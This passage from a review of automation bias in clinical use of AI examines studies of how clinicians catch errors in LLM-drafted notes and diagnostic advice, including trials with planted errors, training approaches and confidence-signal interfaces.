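Some of the early-stage residents' mistakes were probably due to lack of knowledge. Even when the software's estimate was correct, they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group. A resident who can't tell whether a described lesion is malignant has little contrary evidence to disregard, so following the software is closer to guessing with help than to automation bias in the strict sense. Every case came with an estimate, so there is no record of how these residents would have done without one.

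Other responses look more like true deference. When the estimate was wrong but the resident had still classified the lesion correctly, the resident chose the next step that matched the wrong estimate 19% of the time. Residents also reported less confidence in the wrong estimates (a median of 2 out of 5) than in the right ones (a median of 4). So they often suspected an error but sometimes followed the estimate anyway. In terms of the catch rate, these were failures to correct an error rather than failures to notice it.

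The experiment tested how residents react to a wrong number that researchers chose, not to the mistakes an LLM makes on its own. The residents answered an anonymous online form without supervision. Because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, the answer key was the consensus of two radiologists.

### How far experience protects

When the suggestion was wrong, the performance of very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment fell by 37 percentage points, while that of residents in their fourth and fifth years fell by about one. Seniority can't explain this difference, so the residents' results don't show that a few years of training solve the problem.

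Differences in the design of the two experiments might explain their different results. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 30% of the rest wrong. In the residents' simulation, half of the estimates were wrong from the start, so an attentive resident could soon learn to discount them. Many of the wrong estimates were also far off. Written findings such as an irregular mass may also be easier to weigh against a risk estimate than an ambiguous image is.

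*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 11 studies that measured whether expertise changed how clinicians acted on AI advice. Experts followed the AI less than novices did in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts tended to trust AI less or find it less helpful, so clinicians who are more sceptical of AI don't reliably follow its advice less.

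The kind of experience that helps also depends on the error. Medical knowledge is enough to recognise a dangerous dose, but if the draft lists 50 mg, the patient takes 25 mg, and both are ordinary doses, the clinician has to know the patient or check the medication list to catch the mistake. A resident who has been on the ward all week may therefore catch errors in a hospital summary that a senior physician reading about the patient for the first time can't.

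The imaging experiments also made every reader commit to an answer, but a clinician can sign an AI draft without using their expertise to form an independent view. Experience probably helps clinicians catch errors that conflict with medical knowledge, once they are thinking about the sentence. There is much less reason to expect it to help with other errors.

### Hospital summaries by unnamed authors

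LLM drafts rarely look wrong. When speech recognition software transcribed "Camry" as "Academy", the reader could see where to check because the sentence made no sense. An LLM is more likely to produce a false sentence that reads as well as the true ones around it. Readers may find such text more convincing, or it may just lack the clumsy phrasing that used to alert them to mistakes. In either case, readers would miss more errors in polished prose, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

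AHRQ mentions the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who uses an ambient scribe may therefore remember less about the patient than one who wrote the note, and so have less to check the note against. It is plausible that fluent text increases over-reliance, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

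The closest study is from NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each patient had two versions of the hospital course from the discharge summary, one written by their own clinicians and one generated by a tool inside the Epic record software using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

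Ten residents edited the summaries without being told which version came from the AI. They had ten minutes to read a patient's chart, then three minutes to improve each version, in random order. The goal was a summary that was complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation, which here meant any false or mistaken entry.

Eight attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing who had written them. Two attendings judged each pair, for 200 comparisons in total.

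The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the physicians' versions. The attendings found the edited AI versions more complete than the physicians' and about equally concise and cohesive. They saw no difference in confabulation in 129 of the 200 comparisons, preferred the physician's version in 52 and preferred the AI's in 19. In 43 of the 52, the physician's version was only slightly better.

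The AI summaries needed less editing but ended up slightly less accurate. The study can't establish that this happened because clinicians trusted polished AI output. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* offers that plausible explanation and quotes William Small, the lead author, on how AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct.

The residents didn't know which versions were AI-written, so they can't simply have deferred to a machine, though Small and colleagues acknowledge that they may have guessed. The lengths of the summaries could have helped them. The AI versions averaged 282 words (standard deviation 31), while the physicians' versions averaged 226 (standard deviation 135), so someone who had edited a few pairs might have noticed that one version was always about the same length. But if the residents mostly failed to guess, any weaker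 checking must have come from the text itself, which would suggest that fluency was the cause.

The bigger problem is that the attendings rated only the edited versions, and Small and colleagues don't report how many errors either version contained before editing. That leaves two possibilities, shown here with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Version | Errors per draft | Catch rate | Errors remaining |
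|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse drafts | AI | 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Worse drafts | Physician | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Weaker checking | AI | 0.25 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Weaker checking | Physician | 0.25 | 60% | 0.10 |

The attendings would have seen the same edited summaries whether the AI's drafts were worse and the residents checked both versions equally well, or the drafts were equally good and the residents let more of the AI's errors through.

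The drafts may also have been worse. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text, so the tool summarised individual notes, combined those summaries into daily ones, and wrote the hospital course from them. Small and colleagues say that this frequently put events in the wrong order. The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and errors in the sequence of events. Newer models can take in more text and don't need these intermediate summaries.

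The smaller amount of editing may look like evidence of weaker checking, but a breakdown of the edits suggests otherwise.

| Average change per summary | AI version | Physician version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The clearest difference is that residents added far more text to the physicians' versions, probably because those versions had more gaps. They removed about the same amount from both, and a resident would delete a statement that had no basis in the chart. The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of accuracy, since correcting "50 mg" to "25 mg" changes two characters, while cutting a wordy but accurate sentence can change a hundred.

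The ratings are also unreliable, since two attendings gave exactly the same rating in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging. Small and colleagues analysed the 200 comparisons as if they were independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. They also say three minutes may have been too short and so increased the number of errors that residents let through.

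In their conclusion, Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause of the extra confabulations, alongside the model's training data, how the tool processed the notes, the prompt and the study design. They are right to be cautious, because the study is decent evidence that AI-drafted summaries can end up slightly less accurate than physicians' own after a rushed edit, but not that the residents checked the AI's text less well. A repeat that counted the errors in both versions before and after editing could settle the question. NYU has since added links from each fact to the note it came from, which gives reviewers more help.

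### When errors become rare

If models keep improving, clinicians will see fewer errors per draft, but there are two psychological reasons to expect that they will miss a larger share of them. One is vigilance decrement, which in laboratory research usually means that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. AHRQ uses the term for a slower process, in which clinicians become less watchful because the AI so rarely makes a mistake.

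The other is the low-prevalence effect, which doesn't depend on tiredness. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before deciding that something is wrong. A clinician affected this way might skim the last paragraphs of a summary, or notice an odd dose and assume someone had a reason for it.

Vigilance decrement, in the laboratory sense, would make clinicians miss more errors towards the end of a long reviewing session, and a break should help. The low-prevalence effect could make them miss errors even in the first draft of the morning, and a break would do little.

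Better models can still lead to more accurate records despite both effects. If a new model cuts the error rate in drafts by a larger fraction than the share of errors clinicians caught with the old one, signed documents will contain fewer errors even if clinicians stop checking altogether.

Complacency is most dangerous where review used to work well. If drafts average 0.20 errors and clinicians catch a third of them, about 0.13 errors per document remain. A new model that makes half as many errors would leave at most 0.10, even if clinicians stopped checking. But if clinicians had been catching 90% of errors, only 0.02 per document would have remained, and the new model with no checking would leave five times as many.

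The value of review falls quickly as drafts improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and clinicians catch a smaller share of them. At 0.20 errors per draft and a catch rate of 60%, a clinician corrects an error about once every eight drafts. At 0.02 errors per draft and a catch rate of 30%, the clinician corrects one about every 167 drafts. If a careful check takes two minutes, that is about five and a half hours of checking for each error corrected. Catching a missing blood thinner might still justify that time, but it would be surprising if busy clinicians kept checking carefully when they so rarely found an error.

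The catch rate could also fall even if clinicians are just as attentive. Better models may first stop making conspicuous errors, such as contradictions within a note, while still making subtle ones. Clinicians would then catch a smaller share of the errors even if they checked as carefully as before. A hospital that compared catch rates between models could easily mistake the drop for complacency.

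All of this is still mostly a prediction for clinical text. AHRQ bases its warning on research about automation in general, and the strongest evidence for the low-prevalence effect in medicine comes from Evans and colleagues' mammogram study. In the experiments with AI advice, errors were frequent, affecting 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and half of the cases in the residents' simulation. None of these experiments compared how well clinicians caught the same errors when they were common and when they were rare.

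Checking a draft also differs from searching an image for cancer because the reviewer keeps finding things to fix, even when serious errors are rare. Clinicians who use AI-drafted replies to patients nearly always change something, if only the tone. Making these edits might keep them reading closely, but it might equally keep them so busy with wording that they miss a wrong dose.

An experiment could test this by seeding the same errors in one of every five drafts for some clinicians and one of every hundred for others, but it would require a lot of reviewing. If 20 clinicians in the low-frequency group each reviewed 200 drafts, they would see only 40 seeded errors across 4,000 drafts. If the drafts were for real patients, then before any draft reached the record, someone would also have to catch every error the clinicians had missed.

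## What training and onboarding change

Training is the obvious response when clinicians miss errors in AI drafts. But people use the word for at least four different activities:

- Learning to operate the tool: how to start a recording, open the transcript, edit the draft and sign it.
- General AI literacy: what LLMs can and can't do, how to write instructions for them (prompting), and why to check their output.
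- Learning the tool's typical errors: where this particular product goes wrong. A scribe might, for example, often lose medication changes that come up late in a visit.
- Practice with seeded errors: reviewing drafts that contain planted mistakes, then finding out which ones the reviewer caught and missed.

Different kinds of training help with different steps in catching an error. A doctor who learns how to open the transcript has more information to check the note against. AI literacy might make a doctor less inclined to defer to the software, but a doctor who knows that LLMs invent things still doesn't know which line of a particular note is invented. A doctor who has learned the tool's typical errors knows where in the note to look for them.

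Practice with deliberately planted errors gives doctors feedback that they rarely get in ordinary work. A doctor who signs a note that wrongly omits a blood thinner usually never hears about it, so doctors can review drafts for years without learning what they tend to miss. When the errors are planted, whoever planted them can tell doctors which ones they missed.

### What official guidance asks for

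NHS England tells organisations to train staff in the approved use of ambient scribes. Depending on the product and setting, the training may need to cover:

- how to dictate and how to behave in the consultation, including speech patterns and choice of words
- how to get patients' permission
- the clinician's continuing responsibility to review and revise the output, given that it may contain errors
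- retraining when the product gains new functions
- where to get help with technical problems

Most of the list is about how to operate the tool. The item on reviewing output covers the duty to check, but not how to check well. Nothing on the list involves practice at finding errors, although NHS England includes over-reliance and automation bias among the risks that organisations must reduce. In its separate information governance guidance, NHS England asks organisations to make sure that users know they must check outputs thoroughly and that they do so, "for example through policies, training and audits where needed".

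Users must get training in a scribe if it counts as a medical device and its manufacturer decided, when registering it, that they need training to use it safely. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, may also look for evidence that staff have had appropriate training in new technology.

The requirements are more specific for the people who oversee the software. SSLMCs, which represents GPs locally, advises in provisional guidance that every deployment needs a Clinical Safety Officer trained in DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that introduce health software. Basic and intermediate courses in clinical safety are free to NHS staff, and the practitioner-level course costs £475. NHS England's list of training topics includes no equivalent course for the GPs who sign the notes.

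A pilot is a good opportunity to develop better training. NHS England gives the example of City Health Care Partnership, a care provider that used its trial of an AI scribe to create product-specific staff training before a wider roll-out. If a team compares drafts with recordings during a pilot, it can learn which errors the product makes with its own patients and accents, and then teach other staff to look for them.

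*From authoring to editing*, a competency framework for trainee doctors who use ambient scribes, argues that published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians are competent at reviewing drafts or whether they review them at all, because researchers have mostly measured documentation time and the burden on clinicians. This is a fair criticism of most research on scribes, but it is a little too strong for AI drafts in general, since Biro and colleagues measured how well physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients.

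Doctors have traditionally developed their clinical reasoning partly by writing their own notes. Another concern in the framework is that a trainee who has mostly edited AI drafts may have a weaker sense of what a complete note contains, which would make omissions even harder to catch.

### Forty-four trained physicians and three wrong answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians had received much more training in AI than a typical software induction is likely to include. Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, has presented the trial as part of his research programme.

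All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The entry rules required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, and conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians saw the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

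| Outcome | No errors in the advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group still got correct advice on half of its cases. If those physicians did as well as the first group whenever their advice was correct, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 90.5% in the first group. This rough estimate assumes that the cases were equally difficult and that seeing a wrong recommendation in one case didn't affect the next.

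All the physicians had taken the training, so the trial can't measure how much it helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows that wrong advice can still do considerable damage after 20 hours of AI-literacy training that explicitly included critical evaluation. The Lahore researchers have since tested a different remedy, a behavioural nudge, on 72 AI-trained physicians (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

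The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the gap between physicians who got some wrong advice and physicians whose advice was all correct. As in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, that gap may overstate the harm compared with working without AI. In a talk abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial didn't make that comparison.

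### The 27.5-point gain

The Lahore researchers had already run a trial in which some physicians worked without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan who received training in AI, including LLMs specifically. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with an LLM. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, and the trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025.

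Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

The 27.5-point gain measures what access to GPT-4o added for physicians who already had the training. Both groups had the same training before the researchers divided them, so training can't explain why one group did better. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (AEA RCT Registry), gives the aim as testing access to the model among LLM-trained doctors. Qazi's talk abstract credits the gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention", but the trial's design doesn't support that.

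Training may still have contributed. Untrained physicians might have gained only ten points from the same access. Testing that would require four groups, one for each combination of training and LLM access. The effect of training would then be the gain from access among trained physicians minus the gain among untrained ones.

The 42.6% also gives some idea of how physicians in the later trial might have scored without AI. Under the same assumptions as before, the physicians who received wrong advice scored about 62% for diagnostic reasoning on those cases, which would be better than the unaided physicians in the earlier trial. The comparison is shaky, because the two trials had different participants and a recommendation with a planted error may still have contained useful parts. But it illustrates why the gap in scores between physicians given wrong advice and those given correct advice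 is little help in judging whether physicians would be better off without the tool.

### Where the idea of a skills gap came from

Interest in training grew partly out of a disappointing study of GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

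GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% with a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined. The physicians gained almost nothing from having access to the model, even though it could outscore them by a wide margin. Goh and colleagues suggested that training clinicians in prompting might help, or that organisations could build ready-made prompts into their software.

Fourteen of the 50 participants had used the tool once at most, but the trial provides little evidence that experience made a difference. The estimated effect of GPT-4 access on scores was 5 points (−7 to 16) among physicians who used it more than monthly and −0.5 points (−8 to 7) among the rest, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals.

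| Trial | Who had AI training | What differed between the groups | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | Nobody, as part of the trial | Access to GPT-4 | 2 points |
| Earlier Lahore trial, 58 physicians | Everybody | Access to GPT-4o | 27.5 points |
| Later Lahore trial, 44 physicians | Everybody | Wrong advice in three of six cases | 14.0 points |

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that LLM support may help more when it comes with AI-literacy training. But the difference between the Pakistani physicians' gain of 27.5 percentage points and the American physicians' gain of 2 can't be attributed to training alone. Without an LLM, the American physicians scored 74% and the Pakistani physicians 42.6%, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. They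 also had a newer model and more time.

Difficult cases can also produce a large gain. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with LLM support, compared with 37.2% without it. The paper attributes the gain to complex cases, a comparison group with no other resources, and a fixed format for the suggestions that may have encouraged deliberate use. It does not list training as a reason for the gain.

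A better measure of physicians' skill with a model might be how far they score below the model alone when they use it. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the gap in median scores was 16 points. It was 11.5 points among the trained physicians in Pakistan and about 20 in the nephrology trial, which used GPT-5. Training may have narrowed the gap in Pakistan, but the evidence is weak because the trials used different cases, models and scoring.

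A physician could close that gap without catching more errors, by accepting more of the model's output. Doing so would have raised scores in Goh and colleagues' trial but lowered them on the cases with planted errors in the later Lahore trial. A course that increases clinicians' trust in a good model could therefore improve their diagnoses on average while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

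Similarly, a better prompt may lower the produced error rate, p, but it doesn't make the clinician any better at noticing the errors that remain. With an ambient scribe, the clinician may not write a prompt at all, so skill at prompting would hardly matter.

### Experiencing failures instead of hearing about them

Researchers outside medicine have come closer to isolating the effect of training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied 24 people who handled several tasks at once while operating a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the researchers only told the others that it might fail.

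The participants who experienced misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors (failing to act when the alarm stayed silent). But they became no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors, such as acting on a wrong diagnosis.

The comparison group received a warning, roughly like the one clinicians get when an induction session reminds them that AI makes mistakes. Experience worked better than the warning, but only for the type of failure people had experienced. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect on commission errors.

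If clinical review works the same way, practice at finding missing facts wouldn't prepare clinicians for invented ones. A practice set would need to include omissions, unsupported statements, wrong details and wrong attributions. Omissions probably need extra time, since they are the hardest to spot.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, went further and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The result for wrong diagnoses fits that conclusion. But the fall in omission errors suggests that training can reduce part of the problem, and training can be worthwhile for a hospital even if it doesn't eliminate the bias. The review also dates from 2010, long before anyone tested training for reviewers of LLM drafts.

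### Teaching people where a model fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag at MIT taught people which tasks an AI does badly. For *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), they recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer a question themselves or press a button to let an AI answer it. The AI was simulated to be always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

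Fifty of the workers first worked through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question, found out whether they and the AI were right, looked at similar examples and wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI. Another 50 received no teaching, and the remaining 50 received a different kind. All 150 then answered 15 test questions without feedback.

The taught and untaught workers scored about the same overall (58.2 and 57.6) on a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct one. Taught workers scored higher on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but lower on the ones they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8), because they let it answer more questions that it got wrong.

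Only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the teaching may have been more useful than the overall scores suggest.

More discouragingly, only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right lessons, even though the rule was simple and the AI always followed it. An AI scribe's errors are far less regular. The workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, though people who learned the rule may also have been better at the questions. Even the workers with accurate lessons didn't always follow them.

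Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find and describe groups of examples where people relied on an AI too much or too little. Each lesson started with an example from one of these groups. After answering, people got feedback, then a description of the whole group, advice on whether to use the AI there, and figures for how well humans and the AI did on it. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

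In one of two tasks used to test these lessons, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. Those who had the lessons before using the AI were right 82.6% of the time and took 5.9 seconds per image. Those who used the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time and took 7.8 seconds.

In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. The lessons made no difference to accuracy, which was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them.

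| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both, no lessons | Both, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in blurred images | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the wide gap between human and AI accuracy on the questions was one reason for the lack of effect. Knowing where an AI is weak helps only if the person can do better there. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which gave even people without the lessons a clue about when to doubt it.

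The same difference could matter in clinical work. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check an AI scribe's note against their memory of the visit, so it should help to know that the scribe tends to omit medication changes. A doctor who asks an LLM about treatment in an unfamiliar specialty may not be able to judge the answer, even after learning that the model is weak in that area. They would need to check a source or ask a colleague.

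The participants were online workers doing brief tasks, not clinicians reviewing notes. Teaching had no effect on the task with written questions, which are closer to clinical text than the images are.

### Medical students and practising clinicians

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) piloted an exercise with second-year medical students. The students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application with an AI chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them.

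A sample of 185 students used an AI shortly after a lecture on AI's limitations. Their accuracy rose on average, mostly among those who had done worst before using the AI. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse.

Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved. Since every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

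*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* studied GPs and internists before and after an intervention. This design makes it hard to separate the effect of instruction from the effects of having the AI or repeating the task. The evidence still lacks a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to different training and then tests all of them on the same drafts with the same tool.

Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose practice with seeded errors raised the catch rate from 33%, the figure from Biro and colleagues' simulation, to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 130 reviews of seeded errors in each group. If each clinician reviewed four errors, each group would need about 33 clinicians, or somewhat more because the same clinician's results tend to be similar. The comparison group should get the hospital's normal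 induction, since no hospital is choosing between seeded-error practice and no training.

The practice could be short. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft note. At that speed, reviewing 20 practice drafts would take an hour and a half, plus time for feedback. The literacy course in the later Lahore trial took 20 hours.

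*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from process control and visual search and doesn't yet extend to the review of clinical text.

### How long the effects might last

Most of these experiments tested people soon after teaching them. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the test questions came right after the lessons. A hospital that trains its staff once, at launch, needs the effect to last for months, during which clinicians may review thousands of drafts with few serious errors.

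The effect of training may fade. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people an AI's accuracy affected their trust in it, but the effect shrank quickly once they saw the AI at work. If clinicians learn in a seminar that an AI scribe makes mistakes and then see a hundred good notes, the notes may well influence them more than the seminar did.

Experiencing a failure might have a longer effect. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had experienced. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with the aid did. That is encouraging for seeded-error practice, but the study used a simulated control task, so it can't show whether a doctor who misses a planted error will still be checking more carefully months later.

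Onboarding could make checking worse if the demonstration uses only error-free drafts, because this gives clinicians a reason to trust the tool before they have seen it fail. Dratsch and colleagues similarly began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions.

Knowledge of a tool's typical errors can also go out of date. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, the scribe may stop omitting medication changes and start attributing relatives' illnesses to the patient. Clinicians who learned the old pattern would then look for the wrong errors. NHS England advises organisations to plan retraining for updates and new functionality, but a new model can change the errors without adding any functions that users would notice. Someone has to check a sample of drafts after each update to see whether the training material is still right.

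### Training that makes clinicians too suspicious

A clinician who has just missed several planted errors may start to distrust everything the AI writes. They would then catch more errors but also wrongly doubt more correct text. In the visual-search experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Learning where an AI fails doesn't always have this effect. In the traffic-light task, people who had the lessons used the AI's answer more often than those who hadn't (25.5% of the time against 16.5%) and were more accurate. The lessons also covered situations where the AI did better than people, so participants learned when to trust it.

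The published averages from the later Lahore trial can't show whether physicians who noticed an error then began to reject good recommendations. The group with planted errors also had three cases with correct advice, and scores on those cases would have fallen too if this had happened. Comparing the two groups on only those three cases would show whether it did.

The design of a practice set probably matters for the same reason. If every practice draft contains an error, a clinician can do well by changing statements until one turns out to be wrong. Including drafts with no errors prevents that, as long as the feedback also covers correct statements that the clinician changed. But a realistic proportion of faulty drafts would make practice very slow. If one draft in 50 had a serious error, a clinician taking 4.5 minutes per draft would need nearly four hours of practice for each error. Training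 therefore has to make errors much more common than they are at work, and clinicians need to know that, or they may overestimate how often the tool fails.

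## Interface cues: confidence signals, source links and automatic checks

Training can teach clinicians which errors to look for, but they still have to decide how carefully to check each draft. Software can help them decide by showing cues specific to that draft. The main options, confidence signals, source links and automatic checks, help with different steps of catching an error.

| Design | What the clinician sees | How it should raise the catch rate |
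|---|---|---|
| General warning | A notice on every draft that AI makes mistakes | Reminds the clinician to read the draft |
| Overall accuracy | The model's score on a medical benchmark | Corrects an inflated idea of how reliable the tool is |
| Confidence signal | A rating or colour for this case | Directs the most checking to the riskiest advice |
| Highlights | Marks on certain words, such as doses | Makes an error there easier to notice |
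| Source links | A link from each statement to the passage behind it | Supplies the information needed to recognise an error |
| Explanation | The model's written reasons | Gives the clinician an argument to test against medical knowledge |
| Automatic checker | Problems that a second model found | Points to an error the clinician may have missed |

General warnings and overall accuracy figures are the same on every draft, so they can't help a clinician tell a bad draft from a good one. At most, they make clinicians more suspicious of every draft.

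The other five designs can direct attention to the wrong places. In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, for example, AI prompts made readers worse at finding the cancers that the AI had missed.

### The Lahore nudge trial

The Lahore researchers tested two of these cues together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

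The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with the nudge. The nudge consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for the recommendation in that case. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

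- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then the usual safety warning stayed on the screen.

Under that plan, one of the three rating models also wrote the advice the physicians were reading, so the light wasn't a fully independent second opinion.

Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is good evidence that the nudge helped under these conditions, although the true gain could be quite small.

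The nudge trial doesn't show how much of the damage from wrong advice the nudge undoes, because it had no group that received only correct advice. In the earlier Lahore trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The nudge's effect was about half that size, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the nudge trial used a newer model.

Because the accuracy figure and the traffic light always appeared together, either could have produced the gain. Physicians who learned that ChatGPT often fails on benchmarks might have checked every case more carefully and ignored the lights. A trial with four groups (neither cue, each cue alone, and both) could separate the effects. This would matter to a hospital because the accuracy figure is one line of text, while the traffic light requires three models to rate every recommendation.

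The average gain also doesn't show whether physicians checked more selectively or just became more suspicious. Quite different changes, invented here, would produce the same 7.6 points:

| Possible explanation | Change with wrong advice | Change with correct advice | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-aimed checking | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 |
| General suspicion | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 |
| More effort on every case | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

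General suspicion looks effective in the trial because half of the advice was wrong. If the second row were correct, the nudge would lower average scores wherever fewer than about one in five recommendations was wrong. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across signal colours, which would help show whether that row is correct. Reporting scores separately for wrong and correct advice would show this more directly.

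The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial, where GPT-5.1 rated advice that researchers had altered to include errors. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, and a model may be more likely to approve a mistake it has just made.

### What a wrong green light costs

A confidence signal saves time by letting clinicians check some advice less. When advice marked as high-confidence is wrong, they are more likely to miss the error than they would be without the signal.

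In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong recommendations, clinicians would catch 40 without any signal. With the signal, they would catch 60% of the errors marked with a red or orange light but only 10% of those marked with a green one.

| Wrong recommendations with a green light | Caught under red or orange | Caught under green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
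| 40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 60 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

With these numbers, the signal stops helping once 40 of the 100 errors get a green light, and does harm beyond that. The figure to ask a vendor for is therefore the share of wrong recommendations that get a green light. Overall accuracy can hide a high share. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a light that is always green is right 95% of the time.

Averaging several models' ratings should reduce the number of wrong green lights, but only if the models fail on different cases. If each of three models approved one in five wrong recommendations, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would approve the same wrong recommendation less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If they all made the same mistakes, the figure would be 20%.

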